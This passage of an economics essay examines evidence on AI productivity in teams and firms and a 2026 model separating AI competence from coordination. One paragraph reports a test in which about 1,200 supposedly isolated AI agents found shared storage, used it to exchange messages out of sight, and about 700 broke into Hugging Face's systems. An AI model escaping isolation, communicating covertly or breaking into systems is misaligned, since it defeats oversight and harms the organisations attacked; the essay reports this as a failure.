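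According to Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), Bratton and colleagues argue that a well-orchestrated system can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Results on the financial tasks support this. Google's models succeeded 28 percent of the time alone and 74 percent in centralized teams, compared with 46.5 percent for OpenAI's models alone. The gain came from dividing up the work, not from mixing different models, and there was no similar gain on the Minecraft tasks.

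The evidence on teams that mix different models conflicts. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined equal numbers of three small models from different developers, the only change they tried that got teams past the ceiling on independent answers. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The decentralized teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model they included.

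Bertalanič and Fortuna used three models of similar size, whereas many of Kim and colleagues' teams combined strong models with weak ones. Adding a weaker model makes a team's answers more varied, but the new answers may be wrong. Mixing models is therefore more likely to help when they are about equally good and make different mistakes.

Neither study tested teams whose members knew different facts, although such differences mattered in one of Singer and Garzino Demo's examples. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data, which they could not have produced by thinking differently. A test more relevant to the economy might give one agent the nurse's records, another the rules on working hours and a third the code, then compare the team with a single agent that has all three.

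## What happened to output and structure in whole firms

A team can do well on a test without its company producing or selling anything more. To see how much of the gain reaches whole firms, researchers have traced code from first draft to finished product, surveyed executives, and compared startups built around AI with other startups. Most of this evidence shows large gains in individual work but much smaller gains in final output. Economists saw the same pattern with electric motors and computers.

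### Electric motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David compared the two technologies in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. If a factory replaced only the engine with an electric motor, the shaft stayed in place. Machines still had to stand near it, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and running one machine still meant turning the whole shaft.

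A small motor on each machine removed both restrictions, so owners could build lighter, single-story factories laid out in the order of production. But this often meant building a new factory while the old one still worked. Electric motors drove less than 5 percent of US factory machinery around 1900 and about half by around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before.

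In a 2002 article, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for the same pattern with computers, using data on computers in roughly 300 large US companies and a survey of how those companies organized work. Companies with more computers tended to have better-educated staff, more self-managing teams and workers who made more of the decisions. Computers also went with higher productivity mainly in companies that organized work this way. However, the survey recorded each company's organization only once, so it could not show how companies changed over time, and well-run companies may simply be the ones that both buy more computers and organize work this way.

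Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and then rises. Suppose 10 of the scheduling company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. The accounts record their wages as a cost but not the new procedures as an investment, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. If the procedures then raise everyone's output to 20 percent above the original level, measured productivity jumps by a third in a single year. The initial fall is overstated because the accounts leave out the value of the new procedures, and the later gain is overstated because it leaves out the cost of developing them.

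The J-curve has become a popular explanation for disappointing results from AI. Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works* describes it as the basis for the claim that slow organizations, rather than weak models, are holding companies back. Microsoft has an interest in that claim because it sells AI to those companies. The curve is also weak support for it, because a low figure today is consistent with a technology that will produce gains later and with one that won't.

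### Where the extra code goes

Software is a good place to look for lost gains because programmers leave a record at each stage. They save related changes as a commit, then submit commits to colleagues in a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared program. They periodically publish a new version, called a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

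The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work on their own.

| Monthly activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rise by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so these estimates may be too high. For autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues estimate a gain of about 40 percent in commits, while earlier field experiments found about 26 percent. But the same bias would probably affect every row of the table, so it casts less doubt on the decline in gains from the top row to the bottom.

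Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort that AI speeds up less, such as review and design decisions. Let code grow by a factor of $A$ and the human effort in the next stage by a factor of $B$. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. At that value, the output of the stage grows by a factor of

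$$\left[w\,A^{-3} + (1-w)\,B^{-3}\right]^{-1/3},$$

where $w$ is the weight of code in that stage at the start. The table uses $w = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration.

| Code | Human effort in the next stage | Output of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |

Ten times as much code raises output by 26 percent, and even unlimited code would not raise it further. Increasing review and other human effort by 50 percent raises output by 16 percent before AI, and by 50 percent once code is plentiful. As in the 100-day project, human effort becomes more valuable as coding speeds up, because it is the slow part.

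Only some of that slow part is coordination. A reviewer working out what a colleague meant is coordinating, but a designer would have to decide what to build next even when working alone. More capable AI could also help. If an AI could review code as reliably as it writes it, the bottleneck would move to a later stage even if people worked together no better than before. In the model, a tool used near the end of production raises final output more than an equally powerful one used near the beginning, because fewer stages remain to dilute its effect.

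Counting releases also misses changes in how much each release contains. A project that publishes a new version every month may now put twice as much into each one, and the count would not change. Demirer and colleagues partly address this with data from four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a growing share of them have almost no users. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

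### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so its results are probably better than average.

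Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and they cannot tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

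Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44 percent in parts of the codebase created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older parts. The smaller gain in older code resembles the case of David's old factories, though the newer code also used more modern technology.

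Colleagues could not review changes as fast as developers produced them. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

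The available measures don't show that the company became worse at catching errors. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These coarse tests would miss an unnoticed security flaw or a program that no employee understands anymore.

Both studies identify review as a limit, but they differ on how firm it is. Demirer and colleagues assume that AI-generated work is useless until a person has reviewed it, except where AI has fully automated a stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes had no human review by the end, yet about 85 percent of pull requests were still accepted, compared with 91 percent before. So a company can loosen the limit by deciding that it needs less human review, though the drawbacks may not appear for years. He and colleagues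 also measured only as far as pull requests, not releases or sales. Demirer and colleagues find a large gain in pull requests that shrinks at later stages, so the company's gains may have shrunk too.

The two studies also point to different causes of the gains. In the GitHub data, effects grow with each generation of tools and follow the timing of major model launches. At the company, AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases. Their gain grew with accumulated use instead, which would make learning more important than capability. But the company's data are weak evidence against the importance of better models, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison cannot capture improvements that reached everyone, such as better AI reviewers.

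AI developers' own public code has a similar problem with review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organizations and reports that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive contributors seem to account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

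### What executives and payrolls show

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. The average reported productivity gain across all the firms was 0.29 percent over those three years.

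Executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3 percent. They have a good record of predicting their own sales and hiring a year ahead, which is some reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they built that record in ordinary business conditions, and the effects of a new technology are harder to predict. The averages are also approximate, because executives chose from five broad categories and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number to each.

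Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that chatbots saved workers in Denmark about 3 percent of their time, with no effect on pay or recorded hours. An updated version of the paper rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result holds even for intensive users and for workplaces that invested heavily in AI.

Output can rise while pay and hours stay the same. A worker who saves an hour may produce more in a week of the same length, and the employer may keep the gain or pass it on to customers. The Danish results show that AI had not yet changed what employers paid for labor, but they do not measure how much firms produced.

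*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most Danish employers in the affected occupations had introduced chatbots and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. A summary of the paper gives content generation, checking AI's work and connecting AI to other systems as examples. One would expect these changes early in a J-curve, but they would also occur if checking and connecting AI used up much of the time it saved.

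### Firms built around AI

New companies have no old procedures to replace. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studied startups from the investment program Y Combinator and other US startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. Startups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than others of the same age in the same industry. Their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15 percent lower, and their share of engineers was 13 percent higher. Their hierarchies were flatter by half a seniority level.

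Some published figures exaggerate how much smaller AI startups are. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, AI startups in the Y Combinator sample averaged 13 workers, compared with 42 for the others. Much of that gap of almost 70 percent comes from differences in age and industry. In the broader sample of venture-backed startups, the adjusted gap is only 12 percent.

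Smaller firms need fewer layers of managers in any case. If every manager supervised five people, a firm a quarter smaller would need about a fifth of a layer less. This is well short of half a level, so size alone probably does not explain the flatter structure, although a seniority level is not quite the same as a layer of managers.

Kim and Koning compared two ways AI might keep a company small, by helping staff work faster or by being built into the product. Job advertisements from AI startups mentioned tools such as GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as those from other startups. After adjustment for other differences, mentioning these tools did not predict a smaller staff, but building AI into the product predicted about 10 fewer employees. For example, one accounting startup with 10 employees sells an AI that sends invoices and collects payments, and a conventional supplier would need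 many more people to do the same work.

This looks more like an effect of capability than of coordination. The startup is small because its product does work that employees used to do, and fewer employees leave less to manage. But the comparison cannot establish the cause, since founders who prefer small teams may also prefer to build AI products. Similar valuations also don't prove that these firms produce as much as larger ones, because a valuation reflects what investors hope a startup will earn, and investors have had high hopes for AI.

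An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups gives better evidence about the effect of reorganizing (Kim, Kim and Koning, *Mapping AI into Production*, 2026). All the startups received technical training and access to leading models (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

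The startups that studied reorganization found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They did not want more workers than the other group, and they wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment.

Since both groups had the same AI, differences in capability cannot explain the result. But the startups learned where to use AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and a firm can learn that without making its people easier to coordinate. Startups also have few people to coordinate. The gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of firms, and some firms started with very little revenue. One went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week program. Reading case studies is unlikely to double the revenue of a large company with an established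 business.

### What Block announced

Large companies have been removing managers too. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Korn Ferry survey in which about 41 percent of employees said their companies had cut layers of management in the previous year. That figure does not show how many of the companies did so because of AI.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, gave AI as its reason for one of the largest job cuts. HCAMag reports that the company was reducing its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said a "significantly smaller team" using AI tools could do more and do it better.

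AI Native Playbook's *The People* summarizes Dorsey's argument about hierarchy. Managers used to collect information from below, summarize it and pass it up. In a remote company, most of that information already exists in messages, documents and recorded meetings. If an AI can read all of it, an engineer can look up a customer's complaint without waiting for a manager's summary. This is a claim about coordination, and in Garicano's terms the change would free managers for the problems that only they can solve. The argument does not cover a manager's other work, such as settling disputes or deciding whom to promote, and it assumes that the records contain what people need to know.

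Block's announcement shows what the company intended and how many jobs it planned to cut. To judge whether the plan worked, researchers would need to compare Block's output, errors and speed with those of similar companies over several years. Revenue per employee would be a poor measure, because a company that cuts its staff by 40 percent and then loses a fifth of its revenue still has a third more revenue per employee. Block had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so it might have made some of these cuts without AI.

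### Tiny teams in large companies

Executives at companies including a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank told Mollick that their tiny teams were finishing projects on which dozens of people had spent months. These teams were also intruding on the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, the executives said. All of the companies had adopted AI aggressively, and the executives may have remembered the most impressive cases.

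Even if the stories are accurate, they may not need an organizational explanation. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has five such teams of three. If each of the 15 people becomes 10 times as productive, the company's potential output rises by only 1.4 percent, which would be hard to notice. If they become 100 times as productive, it rises by 15 percent, which would be noticeable unless something stopped the work from reaching customers. The executives' range of 10 to 100 times is therefore consistent with both a company that has too few highly productive people and one that cannot use what they produce.

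Mollick favors the second explanation. He thinks companies need AI that many people can use together, either as a participant in the work or as a shared system, and that some companies will have to restructure to get it. The infighting he reports suggests a coordination problem, because the departments now have to agree about work that no longer passes through them.

### Why the totals are still small

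Light use can explain much of the gap between individual gains and national figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and that US employees averaged about 1.8. Most of the earlier studies that Demirer and colleagues review found that AI made people 15 to 50 percent more productive at particular tasks. Applied to 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, those gains would add between 0.7 and 2.3 percent to output, even if they carried through in full. Average use was lower in earlier years, so the three-year gain should be smaller still.

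Much of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that found a gain of 3.6 percent among programmers by the end of 2024, and executives answered the four-country survey no later than January 2026. Better tools have since increased the amount of finished software. In the GitHub data, autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent, although most of the extra code did not reach the final product.

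Poor measurement probably hides some gains. Sales per employee wouldn't reflect a hospital schedule that causes fewer mistakes but costs the same, and the accounts don't record the time that firms invest in new procedures. But people aren't spending more time on new apps, as they probably would be if software companies were producing a great deal of valuable output that the statistics don't count.

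Weak coordination is the most convincing explanation where people already use AI heavily. At the software company, developers produced changes faster than people could review them, even though each reviewer handled twice as many as before, and the company kept up mostly by handing review to AI. Across the whole economy, light use and older models can explain most of what executives report, so the small totals are weak evidence about how well firms coordinate. They will become stronger evidence if employees come to use current models for most of the week and productivity has still risen by only the 1.4 percent that executives expect, because neither light use nor old models could then explain the small gain.

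## The 2026 model that separates competence from coordination

Company records rarely show whether AI helped by raising capability or by improving coordination. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues separate the two using a model where people and AI agents form competing firms. They conclude that better coordination can reorganize an economy in ways that greater competence, their word for capability, cannot. In a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) describe their subject as "how coordination thresholds, not just AI skills, trigger true economic transformation".

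### The best size of a firm

In the paper's worked example, a firm with $m$ workers, human or AI, has total output $F$. Its output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c} \times \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

$L$ is the firm's competence. The next factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises from 2.4 for one worker to 4.5 for six and never exceeds 5.75. The factor $(1+m)^{c}$ is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, where $c$ is the average coordination score of the firm's members. The last factor accounts for workers splitting their attention among more colleagues as the firm grows.

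Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{F}{m} = \ln L + \frac{1.75\,m}{1+m} - (1-c)\ln(1+m).$$

Output per worker is highest where the derivative with respect to $m$ is zero:

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-c}{1+m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^{*} = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1.$$

The best firm size does not depend on $L$, so a more competent firm produces more at every size but has the same best size. Better coordination makes the best size larger.

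| Average coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.78 | 7 | 2.93 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.71 |

At a score of 1 or more, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so no firm size is best. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold *supercooperative*. They admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they prove their general results under broader assumptions.

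### Coders, writers and coordinators

The example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve specialists score 0.75 at coordination. The other two people are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Buyers pay 0.30 for each unit of output, and anyone can earn 0.25 by staying out of these firms.

The product needs both code and text, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, which stays close to the lower one. For a coder working alone it is

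$$L = \frac{2}{1/9 + 1/1} = 1.8.$$

A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

| Arrangement | Output per worker | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders working alone | 3.6 | 1.09 | – |
| Six coders in one firm | 5.0 | 1.49 | – |
| Firms of three coders and three writers | 13.8 | 4.13 | – |
| The same firms with one coordinator each | 13.0 | 4.15 | 2.41 |

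Working with writers nearly triples a coder's pay, although the coder is no better at coding than before. The twelve specialists form two firms of six because the two firms produce a total of 165.3, while a single firm of twelve would produce 158.9.

Adding a coordinator lowers the firm's competence from 5 to 4.4 and reduces output per worker, but raises total output from 82.7 to 91.0. A seventh person equally weak at both tasks, but with a coordination score of 0.75, would raise total output to 85.2, so most of the coordinator's value comes from coordination. Working alone, the same coordinator would earn 0.70.

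Imas and colleagues use the term *mosaic intelligence* for what people with different strengths can do together. Copies of one AI model have no such differences to combine. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes a supporting test of 100 people in six subjects, including mathematics, science and economics. A person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, and pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. The first result is surprising because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the 32 percent gain was calculated from individual scores rather than measured by having pairs work together, it leaves out the time and effort of coordinating.

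### Four kinds of AI

Firms in the model can also rent any number of copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. They sell in a "deep" market, where buyers take any quantity at the going price, and a "niche" market, where nobody wants more than 200 units. Imas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by whether the AI beats every person at both tasks and whether its coordination exceeds 1.

| AI | Competence | Coordination | AI firms in the deep market | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
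|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | Above 9 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | Does not beat the best people | Above 1 | One giant firm | At least 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | Above 9 | Above 1 | One giant firm | At least 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Minimal AGI* matches the average person working alone. In a firm of seven, each copy produces about 4.9 units, much less than a member of a balanced human team. All 14 people therefore keep their jobs. But anyone can rent more copies, so competition pushes the price of a unit down to an AI firm's cost, about 0.20. Specialists' pay falls by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent.

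Imas concludes that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. The paper's evidence does not clearly support that order. It cites studies in which junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7 to 19 percent, while starting pay fell by 4.2 percent. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay, which the model does not account for.

Supercompetent AI reverses the pay ranking of the two groups. The pay in the table corresponds to an AI that scores 12 at both tasks. Specialists move to the niche market, while coordinators join AI firms. An AI firm compares a coordinator with one more copy of the AI, which costs 1. Starting from 1, the coordinator's low competence subtracts 0.92 and better coordination adds 0.39, leaving 0.48. Coordinators, who came last in every test of individual skill, are now the best paid, although they earn only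 a fifth of what they earned before AI.

Firms need coordinators less once AI is supercooperative. According to 新智元, about half of them lose their jobs at that stage, and all of them do under superintelligence. Coordinators then earn only their outside option of 0.25, because a group in the model earns more than that only if all its members have work. Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market. AI is better than they are at everything, but a firm may still hire them if they are cheap enough compared with computing. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes the economy when AI first becomes superintelligent, not what happens if it keeps improving.

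### Why one firm could take over a large market

For large firms, the formula is close to

$$F \approx 5.75\,L\,m^{c},$$

so the coordination score is the scaling exponent under another name. Splitting a large firm into two equal halves multiplies total output by $2^{1-c}$. With a score of 0.95, the two halves together produce about 3.5 percent more than the whole, and with 1.05 they produce about 3.4 percent less. Below the threshold, a growing market fills up with more firms of the best size, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero. Above it, the largest firm has the lowest costs, so nearly all production moves into one firm.

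Before the threshold, firms can also grow faster than the improvement in AI alone would suggest. Suppose a firm is half people, with a coordination score of 0.7, and half AI, with a score of 0.8. The average is 0.75 and the best size is 6. If the AI improves to 0.9, the average rises to 0.8 and the best size to 7.75. Because AI is the better coordinator and coordination matters more in a larger firm, the firm then has a reason to use more AI. If it moves to 80 percent AI, the average becomes 0.86 and the best size 11.5. When people are still the better coordinators, bringing in more AI slows the firm's growth.

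The threshold is sharp only in an unlimited market. With a score of 1.05, a market ten times larger lowers the giant firm's cost per unit by about 10 percent, an advantage that a rival with better products or lower computing costs could overcome. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over. They also say that their scenarios are not forecasts.

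The model also assumes that an outsider can offer to replace the whole industry whenever this would leave everyone at least as well off, so even a giant firm with no competitors only covers its costs. In a real market, a challenger would have to grow as large as the giant before it could match the giant's costs. The giant could therefore charge more, and customers would get less of the benefit.

If coordination keeps improving past the threshold, firms may shrink again. A firm with a competence of 1 needs about 1,220 copies to produce 10,000 units at a coordination score of 1.05, about 500 at 1.2, and 145 at 1.5. Lower prices raise sales, but once buyers have nearly all they want, output per copy grows faster than sales and the firm needs fewer copies. A small AI firm could therefore have either very poor or very good coordination.

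### Why jobs can disappear slowly or all at once

To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the same as the cost of a copy. In one case, AI has a coordination score of 0.96 and its competence rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm in the niche market employs both people and AI, and it gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

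In the other case, AI's competence stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. At first, all twelve specialists work in firms without AI. When coordination reaches about 0.85, each AI copy produces as much as a member of a human team and costs the same. Above that level, AI firms are cheaper, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

The difference is whether people and AI work in the same firm. Combining them helps when their skills are complementary. If a person scores 2 and 1 at two tasks and an AI scores 1 and 2, each has a competence of 1.33 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both has 1.5. As the AI improves, a mixed firm replaces people a few at a time. If people and AI have the same task skills but people coordinate much better, adding AI to a human firm makes the firm worse at coordinating. People then stay in their own firms and all lose their jobs when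 those firms can no longer compete.

Greater competence can also displace people suddenly in the model, so these two cases do not establish a general rule that competence acts slowly and coordination suddenly. In another of the paper's examples, AI's coordination stays at 0.9999 and greater competence alone wipes out the human firms at once. In the sudden case above, raising AI's competence from 4 to about 4.5 would have the same effect as the improvement in coordination. The twelve specialists lose their jobs when AI firms have only about eleven copies each, well before AI is supercooperative.

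### Is coordination what transforms the economy?

In this model, only coordination can replace many small firms with one giant. If "transformation" means a change in market structure, the paper's claim follows from its assumptions. But most people would also count large changes in prices, pay and employment as transformation, and competence alone can cause all of these.

The step from minimal AGI to supercompetent AI shows the effect of competence most clearly, because coordination stays at 0.78. Specialists' pay falls 87 percent, from 2.90 to 0.39, and the cost of a unit from an AI firm falls from about 0.20 to 0.03. AI firms still have about seven copies each. Specialists' pay would keep falling in proportion to any further gain in AI competence. At a competence score of around 20, they would earn no more than their outside option of 0.25, and any gain beyond that would put them out of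 work. Coordinators' advantage in coordination, however, would keep their pay above 0.39 however competent the AI became.

Improving coordination from 0.78 to the threshold, by contrast, only doubles output per copy, while raising competence from 1.69 to 12 multiplies it by seven. Whether coordination could match that gain depends on how far above the threshold it gets. With a score of 1.2, a firm would need about 630 copies to match it, but with 1.05 it would need about 160 billion.

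The paper also gives a condition for when people lose their jobs that includes both drivers. It applies to an economy with one type of human worker, in which firms replace people gradually. With $y_H$ and $y_M$ for the productivity of a human and an AI copy at a task, and $c_H$ and $c_M$ for their coordination scores, firms employ no people when

$$\max\frac{y_H}{y_M} + (c_H - c_M)\,\ln(1+m^{*}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{outside option}}{\text{cost of a copy}}.$$

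The maximum is taken over all tasks, and $m^{*}$ is the best size of a firm that uses only AI. In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at each of 100 tasks, but people coordinate better, with a score of 0.95 against 0.80. The gain from dividing work is smaller than before, so an AI firm's best size is only 1.5. The left side is then $0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64$, which exceeds the right side, 0.60, so people still have jobs. They would lose them if AI's coordination score rose to about 0.88, or if AI became just 8 percent more productive at every task.

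Other economists predict a transformation without any coordination threshold. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models the long-run effects of AI that can do all economically valuable work (2025). In his model, output grows with the supply of computing, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labor's share of national income falls to zero. Imas and colleagues show that their model gives the same results as a standard model of automation if firm size has no effect on productivity. In their example of that case, greater AI competence first raises wages and then lowers them.

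Some of their evidence also suggests that competence is enough. They report that AI has disrupted online freelance platforms more than other work, reducing both jobs and earnings. Freelancers mostly work alone, so they have no colleagues to make up for their weaknesses, and an AI can replace them without being good at teamwork. The remaining listings have shifted toward more complex work.

### Does competence really leave firm size unchanged?

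In Imas and colleagues' model, competence does not affect the best size of a firm because they assume that greater competence raises output by the same percentage at every firm size. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, doubling what each person could produce alone made the best team four times as large.

Imas and colleagues' assumption fits coordination that takes up working time, such as meetings, but some coordination costs do not grow with productivity. If the scheduling company pays a fixed fee to connect each new team to its records, that fee matters less when the team produces more, so larger firms become worthwhile. Real firms have both kinds of cost, so greater competence would probably make them somewhat larger.

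Even in the paper's model, firm size stays the same only if the mix of workers stays the same. A firm might replace its human coordinators with AI that is better at the tasks but worse at coordinating, which would lower its average coordination score and its best size. Imas and colleagues see early signs of this in the small staffs of startups built around AI, though the startups' products may explain their size instead.

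### Coordination or returns to scale?

When the exponent is above 1, economists say there are increasing returns to scale. These can arise without any improvement in how people or agents work together. For example, a company that has written a program can sell a million copies for little more than the cost of writing it. Imas and colleagues include a similar effect when they point out that a large organization can share ideas among all its members. A firm with an exponent above 1 might therefore be good at coordination, or it might just be reusing a program or an idea many times.

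However, their idea goes beyond "returns to scale". Each worker has a coordination score, and a firm's exponent is the average of its members' scores. The model can therefore predict which workers move and what they earn, which a theory of returns to scale alone could not. For example, it predicts that coordinators will leave human teams for AI firms as AI becomes more competent.

Averaging is also a strong assumption. One good coordinator among 99 poor ones barely raises the average, although that coordinator might organize the work of all 99. Similarly, an agent that spreads false information could ruin everyone's work while barely lowering the average.

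A single score also combines how well agents communicate with whether they pursue the right goal. The paper describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area. They used it as a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not do the work they were given. But the agents organized a large joint operation, and better communication alone would not have made them more useful.

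Coordination may also be unable to improve while competence stands still. In the Stanford tests of AI teammates, more capable models were generally better at teamwork, although equally capable models still differed. According to 新智元, Sol Messing, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out to readers of the paper that a deployed model's weights are frozen. It cannot keep learning on the job, and giving it more and more background material confuses it. An AI that could learn on the job would do better alone and be easier to work with because it would remember what its colleagues had told it. The 2026 model treats competence and coordination as separate scores, but a single advance could raise both.

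Messing works for the same company as Imas and colleagues. The paper came out at the end of October 2026, and independent economists do not seem to have published detailed criticism of it yet.

### What to measure

Imas and colleagues would test how total output grows with the number of AI copies, and would also measure each model's competence alone. They would use the same total amount of computing for every generation of models they compare.

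A test of how output grows needs large teams, because the threshold concerns what happens when an already large firm keeps growing. In the paper's formula, a firm of seven copies with a coordination score of 0.78 produces about ten times as much as one copy. The extra output comes from dividing up the work, and output per copy would fall if the team grew any larger. A researcher who tested no more than seven copies would find an exponent of almost 1.2 and might wrongly conclude that the AI was supercooperative.

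Even for small teams, the available estimates are much lower than the formula implies. Ord's range of 0.48 to 0.68 would mean that seven copies produce only 2.5 to 3.8 times as much as one. On cost alone, the best AI firm would then have a single copy, not seven. The formula gives AI copies the same gains from dividing work as it gives people, although the copies all have the same skills. The minimal AGI in the example may therefore be considerably better at teamwork than the AI agents researchers have tested.

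Comparing AI models that perform equally well alone would also help. If their exponents differ, coordination is at least partly a separate ability. If the exponent rises only when individual competence does, the two drivers may be impossible to separate in practice, even though the 2026 model separates them.

Imas and colleagues also want better data on firms. A company with 50 employees and 10,000 AI agents looks small in today's statistics, so they would measure a firm's size by its rented AI as well as its employees, and track its spending on each. They would also track whether AI is replacing people inside mixed firms or whether firms with few people are displacing mixed firms, since the second can eliminate many jobs at once with little warning.

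Finally, they propose following individual workers and their employers over time, which would help separate two effects on pay. One is the direct effect of better AI on a worker's value to an unchanged firm. The other, which they call the *reorganization effect*, comes from the firm changing its size or mix of workers. In one of their examples, a human coordinator's pay falls steadily as AI improves if firms stay the same. If firms can reorganize, the coordinator's pay first rises, because larger firms need coordination more, and falls only later. A rise in managers' pay would therefore not prove that AI is bad at their work.

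## Whether the advances of 2026 came from capability alone

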